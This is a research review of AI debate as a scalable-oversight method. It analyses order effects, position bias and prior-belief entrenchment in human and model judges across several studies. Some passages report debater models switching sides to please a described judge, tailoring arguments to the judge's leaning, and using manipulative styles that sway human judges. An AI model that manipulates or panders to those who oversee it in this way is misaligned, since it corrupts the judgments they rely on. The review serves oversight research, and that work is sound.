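For short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that people who give a single rating at the end would favor the earliest evidence (primacy), while people who give a rating after each item would favor the latest (recency). For complex tasks, they predicted recency in both cases, because combining a lot of evidence at the end is hard and people instead adjust their belief as they go. A debate about a difficult question is closer to the complex case, so under this theory a blind judge may also favor the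 last speaker.

Some of the evidence supports the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed, and stronger recency when the items differed more in value. The effect persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. But Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe an earlier account by Hastie and Park that predicts nearly the opposite: judgments tend to show primacy when people form them as information arrives, and recency when people make them later from memory.

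### A mock trial with more and fewer ratings

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, directly compared the two ways of rating. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, followed by four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. About half of the participants rated the probability of guilt after every piece. The others rated it twice, once after each side had presented all its evidence. The researchers also varied which side came first.

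Order mattered only for the people who rated every piece. Their final probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts of guilty or not guilty also depended on the order (p = 0.011). In the group that rated twice, the order had no significant effect on either measure. A direct comparison of the two groups supports this difference, since the interaction between order, stage and way of rating was significant (p = 0.005).

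In a second study, with 93 people, participants rated each piece of the first side's evidence but gave only one rating for the whole of the second side's. The average probability of guilt was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on rating the latest evidence piece by piece, and not just on hearing it last. This is plausible, but a study of this size could have missed a modest effect, and the two studies used separate groups of participants.

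Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency in complex tasks however people gave their ratings, and the results count against this. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judged a whole set of evidence fitted it into a coherent story, in which the order of the sets mattered little. They also concede that their task may have been too easy to make people resort to adjusting their judgments step by step.

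The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to these estimates to predict each person's ratings. For people who rated every piece, the ratings did not differ significantly from the predictions at any single stage. For people who rated twice and heard the defence last, the final rating averaged 0.50, well below the predicted 0.63.

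The group closest to Bayes' rule was also the one with the order effect, which has at least two possible explanations. The order may have changed how strong each piece of evidence seemed, so people could have updated correctly from biased estimates of its strength. Small errors may also have accumulated. Each prediction started from the person's own previous rating, so a slight error in the same direction at every stage could add up without being detectable at any single stage. This group's ratings did differ from the predictions when all stages were taken together (p = 0.004).

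These results may not apply directly to debate experiments. The group without an order effect still gave a rating halfway through, so the study compares many ratings with few, not with none. What each rating covers may also matter more than the number of ratings. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated once per round, after reading a speech from each side, and did not see either speech until both debaters had finished. Each rating therefore covered both sides, which should leave less room for the last-speaker advantage than a rating after every speech. The mock trial did not test ratings given in this way.

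### Language models that rate their own chances

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, collected repeated confidence ratings from the debaters rather than the judges. Ten language models held 60 debates on six policy motions. After writing each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The prompt described this rating as a bet.

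Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' confidence ratings should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a rating above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves under three conditions.

| Debate against a copy of itself | After the opening | After the closing |
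|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Told that its chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Told that the opponent was equally capable, with ratings shown to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Stating the correct chance of winning removed the initial overconfidence but did not stop confidence from rising later. Showing each debater the opponent's ratings made almost no difference, even though each could then see that the other side also expected to win.

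These results are weak evidence about judges. Each debater rated its confidence just after writing a speech for the side it was defending and before seeing the opponent's speech from that round. Writing the speech may have raised its confidence, and judges don't write speeches. The study also had no condition in which debaters gave only a final rating, so repeated asking may not have caused the rise. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old. Prasad and Nguyen did use AI judges, but only to name a winner and give a confidence for each debate.

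The debate experiments by Kenton et al., Elasky et al., and Carro et al. did not compare model judges that rated every round with those that rated only at the end. The human results are therefore the best guide to how rating every round might affect a model judge, but they may not apply to models.

### Readings that leave no trace

With a model judge, an experimenter can record running confidence without letting the judge see its earlier ratings. The method extends the hidden prior verdict to every round:

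1. Give a copy of the judge the question and the debate up to the end of the current round.
2. Ask the copy for a verdict, and record its stated confidence or the probabilities of the two answer tokens.
3. Discard the copy, including the question and the reply, and continue the debate from the original context.

If the experimenter instead leaves each question and rating in the transcript, the model becomes a committed judge with several earlier verdicts in its context. A chart of the round-by-round probabilities would look the same for both methods, so a reader needs to know which one the experimenter used.

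Elasky and colleagues took readings of this kind at two points, by calling judges on the opening speeches alone and on the full debate. They found that the later speeches rarely changed most judges' verdicts. Readings after every round would show when the changes happen. This would take one extra call per round, though each call has to process the transcript so far.

The readings have two limitations. First, each comes from a fresh copy of the judge that has read the debate only up to that point, so they don't show one judge changing its mind. A model that receives the whole transcript at once may never form a verdict like the one its copy gave after round one. Second, an unfinished debate is a different input from a finished one. A copy that stops after the first round may treat an unanswered argument as a concession, although the reply comes in the next speech. Telling the copy that the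 debate is unfinished would reduce this problem, but the prompt would then differ from the one for the final verdict.

A discarded reading can also affect the debate indirectly. If the experimenter shows it to the debaters, as Michael and colleagues did with their judges' ratings, the debaters will write different speeches. If the experimenter uses it to decide when to end the debate, it determines how much the judge reads. In both cases, the judge's final verdict depends on the reading even though the judge never sees it.

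An experimenter can compare separate groups of human judges after every round by randomly assigning each judge a round to stop after. One group gives its only verdict after the first round, another after the second, and so on. Letting judges choose when to stop would bias the comparison, because those who stopped early would be the ones who found the question easy.

An experimenter could test how visible ratings affect a model judge by giving the same finished transcripts to judges who see their earlier ratings and to judges who don't. Judges who see their ratings should keep their prior verdict more often if choice-supportive bias is the stronger effect, and less often if they adjust as Hogarth and Einhorn describe, in which case the last speaker should also win more often. A third group, with each earlier rating replaced by a placeholder, would show whether the number itself matters or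 only the interruption.

Finished transcripts keep the arguments the same for every group, but they remove one of the main benefits of asking the judge for an early verdict, which is that the debaters can respond to it. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater won after learning what the judge had misread. Measuring that benefit requires live debaters. It also requires some debates in which the debaters learn the judge's doubts but the judge's context contains no record of having stated them.

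## Simultaneous and sequential arguments

In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes a speech for the round before seeing the other's. In a sequential debate, one debater goes first and the other reads that speech before writing. The choice of format can favor one side, whatever the judge believed beforehand.

Kenton and colleagues call their debaters Alice and Bob. If the two write sequentially for three rounds, with Alice first, Bob can reply to all three of her speeches, but Alice can reply only to his first two, so his last goes unanswered. If they write simultaneously, neither can reply to anything in the first round. In the second and third rounds, each replies to the other's speech from the previous round, and both final speeches go unanswered.

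| Rounds | Sequential: opposing speeches Alice / Bob can answer | Simultaneous: opposing speeches Alice / Bob can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

Even in a simultaneous debate, the judge has to read one speech before the other. Kenton and colleagues always printed Alice's speech first, in both formats. Their prompt told the judge which answer each debater was defending, but not whether Bob had seen Alice's speech when he wrote his own. In the simultaneous debate about supersonic flight, the debater for Statement 2 had not seen the other side's mention of Concorde when denying that a working aircraft existed. A judge who reads that denial right after the speech that mentions Concorde could easily mistake it for a failed reply.

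Simultaneous turns therefore remove Bob's informational advantage but not any effect of reading order. They also make that effect easier to measure, because an experimenter can swap the order of the two speeches in each round and ask the judge again. In a sequential debate, this would put replies before the speeches they answer, so the experimenter has to rerun the whole debate with the other side opening, and the debaters will then write different speeches. *When Order Matters* (2026) makes the same point about groups of models that answer a question one after another.

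Researchers disagree about whether speaking first or second is an advantage. Prasad and Nguyen hid each debater's current speech from its opponent, partly to keep the first speaker from having an advantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges favored the first speaker, but the main experiment comparing simultaneous and sequential arguments found an advantage for the second.

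### A second-speaker advantage on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran simultaneous and sequential debates with the same debaters, judge and questions. The questions had no agreed right answer, and most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Others were easier, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he does not have.

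The four debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its view, leaving 145 of the original 300.

Each debate had three rounds, with about 200 words per speech. The judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave its only verdict after reading the whole transcript. In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once. If speaking order makes no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 of each pair's 290 debates.

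The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The researchers show the win counts only in a graph, but the significance level implies a minimum. In a two-sided test, 290 debates require at least 163 wins (56%) for significance at the 5% level and 174 (60%) at the 0.1% level. The researchers call the five results highly significant, so the second speaker's share was probably closer to 60% than to 56%, if not higher.

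The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing, in which o3 won 76% of the sequential debates. When the same model wins from both speaking positions, each position gets one win, so a large difference in skill can hide an effect of speaking order.

### The first speaker chose its side

The second speaker's success may have come less from speaking second than from the side it defended. In the sequential debates, the opening model chose a side, and its opponent had to argue the other. Before choosing, the opening model read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own belief. Models often chose the side that the described judge would like. The actual judge never received this description and had instructions to be objective.

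The opening model therefore often defended a view it had rejected when asked directly, while its opponent defended the view the opening model had originally held. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably shared many of the debaters' moral views, particularly on questions like the one about the personal trainer. If so, it would have tended to favor the second speaker's side even if that side had spoken first.

Suppose the judge picks the conventional side 85% of the time, wherever it appears in the transcript, and the opening model chooses the unconventional side on 60% of the questions. The second speaker then wins 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57% of the debates. In a pairing of 290 debates, that result would be statistically significant even though speaking order had no effect. The 60% is invented, but the 85% is close to how often this judge chose the same side of a question across repeated debates.

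Carro and colleagues argue that their design rules out such effects because each model opened once. This gives each model a turn in each position, but it doesn't always do the same for each side. If both models choose the same side when they open, that side speaks first in both debates. Counting the second speaker's wins only where the models chose different sides would be a fairer test, and the researchers already have the transcripts.

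The judge read each of their simultaneous debates twice, once with the speeches printed in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The share of wins for the side printed second would show how much of the advantage comes from reading order alone.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues cited the 2025 result as their reason for using simultaneous debates. This precaution is easy to take, so it makes sense even if the true advantage is small.

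### Two comparisons that found no difference

Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential arguments on their own question sets. They thought Bob might benefit from a final speech that Alice could not answer, but they found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of advantage. Alice always defended the first answer, and the order of the answers was random, so Bob defended the correct answer in about half the debates. A bias towards Bob makes the judge more accurate in those debates and less accurate in the rest. The table shows an imaginary judge who is right 75% of the time, before and after a bias of ten percentage points towards Bob.

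| | Right when Alice has the correct answer | Right when Bob has the correct answer | Overall accuracy | Debates Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Bias towards Bob | 65% | 85% | 75% | 60% |

The bias gives Bob 60% of the wins, about the advantage that Carro and colleagues seem to have found, but does not change overall accuracy. If the bias instead multiplied the odds in Bob's favor by 1.65, he would win 59% of the debates and accuracy would fall by about one point. Even a comparison across all 640 questions for which the judge and debaters had the same text could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

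Kenton and colleagues also recorded whether judges chose the first or second answer, which in their setup shows whether Alice or Bob won. They compared these choices across protocols but not between sequential and simultaneous debates.

Another of their tests gives a better reason to expect a small effect on these tasks. Cutting simultaneous debates from three rounds to one removed all four replies but made no significant difference to accuracy, so one more reply for Bob probably adds little. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that most of their judges rarely changed their verdict because of anything said after the critic's first statement.

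The other null result comes from Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They measure how much a debater gains by arguing for the truth. The same debater defends the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. If *a* is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer in the first run, and *b* the probability that it gives to the wrong answer in the second, their formula simplifies to:

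agent score difference = 2 × (a − b)

The highest possible score is 2. Neither the format nor the number of turns had a significant effect.

| Format | 2 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous | 1.383 | 1.423 |

This measure can miss a second-speaker advantage too. Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.4. If the debater speaks first in both runs and the judge favors the second speaker, the probabilities might fall to 0.7 and 0.5, but the score would still be 0.4.

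The experiment was also small, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. It used 100 school arithmetic problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. Without any debate, the judge scored 1.235, which corresponds to giving the right answer an average probability of 0.81. Speaking order matters less when the judge can work out most of the answers on its own. The researchers suspect that the problems were too simple for the number of turns to matter.

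### Tasks, judges and statistical power

These three results are compatible, because only Carro and colleagues counted how often the second speaker won. The other two teams used measures in which a bias towards one speaker largely cancels out, so more data alone would not have led them to the same finding.

The type of question may also matter. A judge can check an arithmetic argument whoever makes it, but no calculation settles a moral dilemma, so an unanswered closing speech could sway the judge more on moral questions. Each study used its own questions and its own judges, so we cannot separate the effects of the two. All of the judges are now several generations old.

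A better test would use questions with known answers, assign the sides at random, let each side open half the debates, and record who wins as well as whether the judge is right. Adding a short closing reply from Alice to some of the sequential debates would show whether any advantage for Bob comes from having the last word or from reading Alice's speech before giving his own. If the advantage then moved to Alice, the cause would be having the last word.

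Rating the evidence step by step produced a recency effect in Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial. It cannot explain the second speaker's advantage in the debates that Claude 3.5 Haiku judged, because Haiku gave only one verdict per debate.

### Was the judge following its own view?

Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge relied heavily on its prior beliefs, because it tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who argued or how. For each question, they calculated the share of verdicts that went to the side the judge chose more often. This share is always at least 50%, and even coin flips would average more than that, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. The last column gives this chance average.

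| Format | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

The researchers infer that the judge was most willing in consultancy to depart from its prior beliefs. However, they never asked it for a verdict without a debate, so the percentages show how often its verdicts agreed with each other, not with a known prior verdict. The verdicts may have agreed because one side had the better arguments each time. For example, a judge with no prior commitment could decide, after hearing both sides, that a trainer should not invent certifications.

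A further problem with the sequential figure is that, on questions where the same side always spoke second, a judge who favored the last speaker would also have chosen that side every time. The simultaneous figure is more reliable because the researchers printed each side first equally often.

Agreement should be lower in consultancy in any case, because the judge heard only one side and half of the consultants argued for each side. If the judge always believed the consultant, agreement would be 50%. Agreement was 77.7%, so about 6.2 of the 8 verdicts on a typical question went to the more popular side. At most four of those came from sessions in which the consultant argued for that side. The judge therefore rejected at least 55% of the consultants who argued for the less popular side, even though nobody opposed them.

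Recording a hidden verdict before the debate would have taken only one extra call per question. If the judge's final verdict usually matched it, that would support the researchers' explanation but would not prove entrenchment. They recommend measuring judges' prior beliefs in future work.

### Telling the debaters what the judge thinks

The judge personas show what debaters may do when they learn which way a judge leans. In one example, a model had prioritised doing one's duty over retribution in its earlier answers. The researchers then told it that the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, and asked which side it wanted to defend.

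All four models often abandoned their earlier position when they read such a description, and rarely did so without one. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The prompts were otherwise almost identical, and both told the model that its goal was to convince the judge, so the description was probably the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

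A debater that uses the judge's early verdict to decide what to argue is following its instructions, since it has to persuade the judge and has learned what the judge is likely to accept. But this would be a problem in any debate that lets a debater choose its side. Kenton and colleagues studied one such format, open debate, in which a debater defends the answer it would give on its own. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debater, that answer was right 84% of the time. If the debater instead chose whichever answer the judge already favored, its choice would be right only as often as the judge's early verdict, and the stronger model would be defending the judge's mistakes.

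Assigning the sides prevents this, but debaters who know the judge's leaning can still tailor their arguments to it, as the honest debater did in the debate about Pashkov. The persona experiment cannot show whether tailoring helps honest or dishonest debaters more, because its questions had no right answers.

It also cannot show whether appealing to the judge's views works, because the judge did not hold the views in the description. A persona is less specific than a stated verdict, too. A debater can tell which answer the judge prefers from a stated probability of 70%, but has to guess it from a description of the judge as vindictive.

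The judge's own views may also explain why debaters won more often when they defended what they believed, even though GPT-5-chat, comparing single arguments by the same model, rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' beliefs, so it tended to choose their preferred side even when the other side argued better. GPT-5-chat had less reason to favor that side because it was asked only about the quality of the arguments.

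### A rebuttal in a later message or side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi found that models accepted a rebuttal more often when it came as a follow-up than when it appeared side by side with their original answer, which bears on how to present a debate to its judge. They tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. They paired a model's answer and reasoning with another model's reasoning for a different answer, then either sent the opposing reasoning as a follow-up message or started a new conversation and asked the model to judge both responses.

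When the model's original answer was wrong, the opposing one was right, so the researchers could measure both corruption and correction. The table gives averages across the eight models.

| | Follow-up message | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned for the opposing one | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 66% | 56% |

The side-by-side format prevented more corruptions than corrections, so its net benefit was slightly larger, at 24.6 percentage points compared with 21.1.

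The averages combine very different results from individual models. Llama-3.3-70B adopted the opposing answer 86.0% of the time after a follow-up and 56.5% of the time side by side. GPT-4o-mini adopted it less often after a follow-up (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of the gap. The side-by-side prompt instructed the model to analyze both lines of reasoning before answering, while the follow-up prompt called for only a letter. The side-by-side prompt also did not identify which response was the model's own. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same instructions and the same opportunity to reason.

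Wording had a much larger effect than format. The models adopted the opposing answer 24.1% of the time when the follow-up message gave only that answer, in the neutral style of a form, and 84.5% of the time when the message was a casual remark that the answer "should be" the opposing one. Neither message gave a reason.

A debate judge might give the second speaker's reply more weight if each speech arrives as a separate message instead of as part of a single transcript, because the reply then seems more like a follow-up. This might be particularly likely if the judge has already said which side it prefers. This is a guess, since Kim and Khashabi's models were defending their own answers, not choosing between two debaters. An experimenter could test it by giving the judge the same speeches in both forms.

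## Which side the judge reads first

Even with simultaneous turns, the judge has to read one side first. Three effects can then favor one side, and experimenters often report them together as position bias. The judge may prefer the answer labeled A, or the one labeled B, wherever that side's speeches appear. It may give extra weight to what it reads first or last. Or it may settle on an answer during the opening speech and discount what follows. An early verdict usually helps the first speaker, but if the opening speech is unconvincing, the judge may settle on the other answer.

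In most experiments, side A also speaks first, so a judge's preference for A could come from the label, the speaking order, or an early verdict. Swapping the labels while leaving the speeches in place tests for a label preference. Swapping the speeches while leaving the labels in place tests for an order effect, although an early verdict would also show up in that test. To detect an early verdict, an experimenter could vary how convincing the opening speech is and check whether the same later speeches persuade the judge less after a convincing one.

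### People judging detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate between language models about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, the one whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and Side A always went first. Each judge gave a single verdict, at the end.

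The study's main finding is that verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards a side when its speeches used one of four manipulative styles (p = 0.002). The effect of speaking order was a secondary finding, but it was at least as large.

| Debates | Accuracy, correct side first | Accuracy, correct side second | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (369 judges) | 63% | 41% | 63% and 59% |
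| Without manipulation (72 judges) | 75% | 32% | 75% and 68% |

The last column restates the accuracy figures. When the correct side speaks second, every wrong verdict goes to the first speaker, so 41% accuracy means that 59% of judges chose the first speaker. Over both orders, 61% of judges chose the first speaker.

The judges were right only about half the time. If they had ignored the arguments and picked the first speaker 61% of the time, they would have been right in 61% of the debates that the correct side opened and 39% of the others. Both real figures are only two points higher. These judges could barely tell the culprit from the other suspect, and an undecided judge is easily swayed. Debates in which the culprit was easier to identify would probably show a smaller order effect.

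Speaking first helped a debater about as much as using a manipulative style. Judges chose the manipulative side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so manipulation roughly offset the disadvantage of speaking second.

### Order or story?

The researchers used only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. In two stories the first speaker accused the culprit, and in the other two the first speaker accused the innocent rival. The difference between 63% and 41% could therefore come from the stories themselves, without any effect of order, if the culprit happened to look guilty in the first pair and the rival in the second.

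Balancing the order keeps it separate from correctness but not from the story, because each story was paired with only one order. The effect of order is therefore still confounded, although the researchers argue that balancing avoids this. They report p < 0.001 by treating the 369 judges as independent evidence about order, but there were only four stories. Even if the first speaker had won a majority in all four, a test that counted stories instead of judges would give p = 0.125.

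The same paper published verdicts from six language models, which judged every debate before the researchers recruited people, but it didn't compare them with the human verdicts. On the four debates without manipulation, the models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%), compared with 71% for people. If the transcripts themselves made the first speaker's suspect look guiltier, the models should have favored the first speaker too. This weakens the story explanation but doesn't rule it out, since 24 verdicts are few and people may find different things suspicious than models do. GPT-5.4, one of the six, was right about all four debates, though it may have seen the published mysteries in training.

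Having the judge read the two sides in the opposite order would have settled the question. This would have required no new speeches, because the models wrote their accounts and arguments independently and aimed their rebuttals at a fixed summary of the other side's claims. The second speaker therefore had the last word but had not read the first speaker's speeches, which helps explain why the result differs from the second-speaker advantage in sequential debates.

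Even if order was the cause, the experiment cannot show which of the three effects was responsible. The first speaker was always called Side A and opened each stage. Its opening presented selected facts that favored its case, which could lead a judge to an early verdict. The debates were also short, at roughly 600 to 800 words, with a single verdict at the end, so the belief-adjustment model would probably predict primacy.

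In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), the side that spoke last had won about 68% of 6,058 written debates from debate.org, as judged by the site's human users. Recency may not fully explain this, because the second debater usually joined by accepting a challenge, and people may prefer to accept challenges from opponents with weak opening arguments.

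### Letters, places and the last word in older models

Liu and colleagues then tested the effects separately in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using about 1,300 of the debates. They balanced the sample so that each side spoke last in half the debates and won half of those by audience vote.

The prompt contained the whole debate, followed by an instruction to name one of two participants as the winner. Both models favored whichever participant the instruction mentioned second. The order of the speeches stayed the same and only the wording of the instruction changed, so this "second candidate" bias was not caused by who spoke second.

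The labels given to the two sides also affected the verdict. Exchanging the letters A and B changed GPT-3.5's verdict in 237 debates, and in 178 of those it chose the side labeled B both times. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 40 debates and chose B both times in 36. Labels that suggest a value had a larger effect. When the sides were labeled "1" and "−1", exchanging the labels changed 589 of GPT-3.5's verdicts, and in 556 of those it chose "−1" both times. Exchanging M and N had little effect, so the researchers attribute the preference to how people usually use the labels. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by choosing labels with few associations, such as M and N.

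Speaking order had a separate effect. With the sides labeled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last in 64% of the debates and GPT-4 did so in 55%, compared with 50% for the audience. These were sequential debates between people, so nobody answered the final speech. The balanced sample controls for the audience's opinion of the two sides, but the models may have given the unanswered speech more weight than the audience did.

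Khan and colleagues found position bias in AI debates, but their test could not separate the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of speaking order. Debater A always argued for answer A and always spoke first, so swapping the sides changed both. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive of their judges to the swap. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive as people were when both judged debates. People were more sensitive when they had to answer without a debate, which again suggests that order matters most to judges with little information. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as an assistant always chose A, so it was useless for measuring confidence.

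Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident when swapping the sides changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but it was still more than 98% confident in 25% of cases, which apparently means 25% of the reversals. So a judge can be highly confident in one order and still give a different verdict in the other.

### Newer judges

Carro and colleagues showed the model judges each of their simultaneous debates in both orders. Three open-source models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, strongly favored the side they read first. The table covers judges instructed to hold a true general belief about the topic. The last two columns are derived from the accuracy figures.

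| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second | Average of both orders | Chose the side read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.1% | 82.8% |

Debate helped all three judges when they read the sides in one order and harmed them in the other, but the average over both orders shows only the harm. Reading order also affected judges with a false belief. When the correct side came first, Llama improved from 25.2% to 45.8% and Gemma from 11.3% to 25.0%. Llama also favored the first side when its instructions planted no belief, so the planted beliefs did not cause the preference.

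Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, but a more capable judge isn't always less prone to position bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o debated factual claims about COVID-19 and the climate before two model judges, GPT-4o itself and the small Qwen-2.5-7B. Whether the correct debater spoke first made more difference to GPT-4o than to Qwen. Even a capable judge therefore needs to be tested in both orders.

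The newer models that judged the detective debates, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no preference for the first speaker. The six models chose the first speaker in 40% of their verdicts on the 64 manipulated debates, close to the 38% for the debates without manipulation. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of these models towards the manipulated side, so the 40% does not come from a neutral sample. The models also read each debate in only one order, so a lean towards the second speaker could again come from the stories rather than the order.

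When models answer a question as a group, the order in which they speak can also affect the answer. *When Order Matters* reports that a strong model's influence on the group's answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke before two weaker models than after them. In such a group, the first speaker affects what the others write, whereas in a debate with a separate judge, it affects how the judge reads the arguments.

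*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) found that the order of the sides had almost no effect when two models debated whether a document was relevant to a search query. Swapping which side went first left 654 of 676 labels unchanged. Of the other 22, 14 changed in one direction and 8 in the other. The comparison includes only cases in which the two models reached agreement, and order would be more likely to matter where they did not.

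### What the order swap removes

The standard remedy is the order swap, in which the judge reads the same debate twice with the two sides swapped and the experimenter combines the results. Khan and colleagues made this easier by keeping the letters A and B and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts, so the speeches never mentioned them and still made sense after the swap. With human judges, each order needs a separate group.

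We can use log-odds to see what the swap can remove. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of its odds. A value of 0 means an even chance, a positive value favors the answer and a negative value counts against it. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, which is the same as adding log-odds, so we can sum the influences on a judge.

Suppose the arguments and everything else the judge ought to consider add up to +0.2 for one side. The judge adds 0.8 to whichever side it reads first. It had also given an early verdict for the other side, and its attachment to that verdict subtracts 0.5.

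| Influence on the judge | Side read first | Side read second |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Place | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Pull of the prior verdict | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **+0.5** | **−1.1** |
| Probability | 62% | 25% |

The average of the two totals is −0.3, a probability of 43%. Averaging cancels the effect of position, which changes sign when the sides swap places, but it doesn't cancel the pull of the prior verdict, which is tied to the same answer in both readings. On the evidence alone, the judge would give this side a probability of 55% and choose it, but with the prior verdict, the judge rejects it even after a perfect order swap.

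The same limit applies to any preference for the content of an answer. Liu and colleagues randomized both the labels and the order of the two sides in the instruction. But GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the side supporting the debate's motion, and GPT-4 towards the side opposing it.

Averaging over both reading orders cancels the effect of an early verdict formed from the opening speech only if both sides' openings are equally gripping. If one side's opening adds 1.0 in its favor when read first and the other side's adds only 0.4, half of the difference remains, which shifts the average by 0.3 toward the side with the more gripping opening. With evidence of +0.2 for that side and no prior verdict, the two readings would be +1.2 and −0.2, and their average +0.5. A debater who expects an order swap therefore still has a reason to put its most striking claim first, even if the claim later turns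 out to be weak.

### Combining the two readings

The swap also works less well when the experimenter combines the two readings only after reducing each to a verdict. In the example, the judge chooses a different side in each order, so the verdicts alone look like a tie. If the judge's probabilities are available, the experimenter can average each debate's log-odds across the two orders and then choose a side.

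A third method is to average accuracy over both orders, as in the table for Carro and colleagues' judges. This keeps much of the error caused by reading order, because it counts every pair of contradictory verdicts as half right. Gemma's accuracy differed by 65 percentage points between the two orders, so it must have contradicted itself on at least 65% of the debates. Its average of 62.1% is its expected accuracy when it reads each debate once in a random order. Combining its confidence within each pair might have given a much higher score or a lower one, depending on which of the contradictory verdicts it was more confident in.

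Keeping only the debates on which the two verdicts agree would discard about two thirds of Gemma's debates. Most of those left would be ones in which one side had a large advantage or the judge already had a strong belief. An entrenched judge gives the same verdict in both orders every time, so this filter favors entrenched verdicts and makes them look reliable.

Instructions are not a dependable substitute for swapping the positions. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner and not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment. The model had previously leaned towards the participant named second in the instruction. With the new prompt, it leaned towards the other participant, who was arguing for the motion, more than it did when the researchers randomized the positions. They suspect the prompt introduced an opposite bias instead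 of removing the original one.

### How large the two effects can be

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that reading order and the judge's own belief have roughly equal effects on accuracy. When Gemma's belief was true, its log-odds of a correct verdict were 2.90 if the correct side came first and −0.88 if it came second. Half of that difference, about 1.9, is the effect of order. When its belief was false and the correct side came first, the log-odds were −1.10. Half of the difference between 2.90 and −1.10, or 2.0, is the effect of belief. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.9 for order and 1.0 for belief.

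For both models, being read first helped a side nearly as much as having the judge instructed to believe it. The values are approximate because the calculation treats the share of right answers as the judge's probability on a typical question. Being instructed to believe something also differs from reaching a verdict independently. Still, swapping the order would remove only one of two effects of similar size.

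To measure the effect of showing a judge its earlier verdict, an experimenter must have the judge read each debate in both orders with the verdict visible and in both orders with it hidden. Averaging the two orders within each condition removes the effect of reading order, and the difference between the two averages is the effect of seeing the verdict. Any bias in the model's weights remains in both averages.

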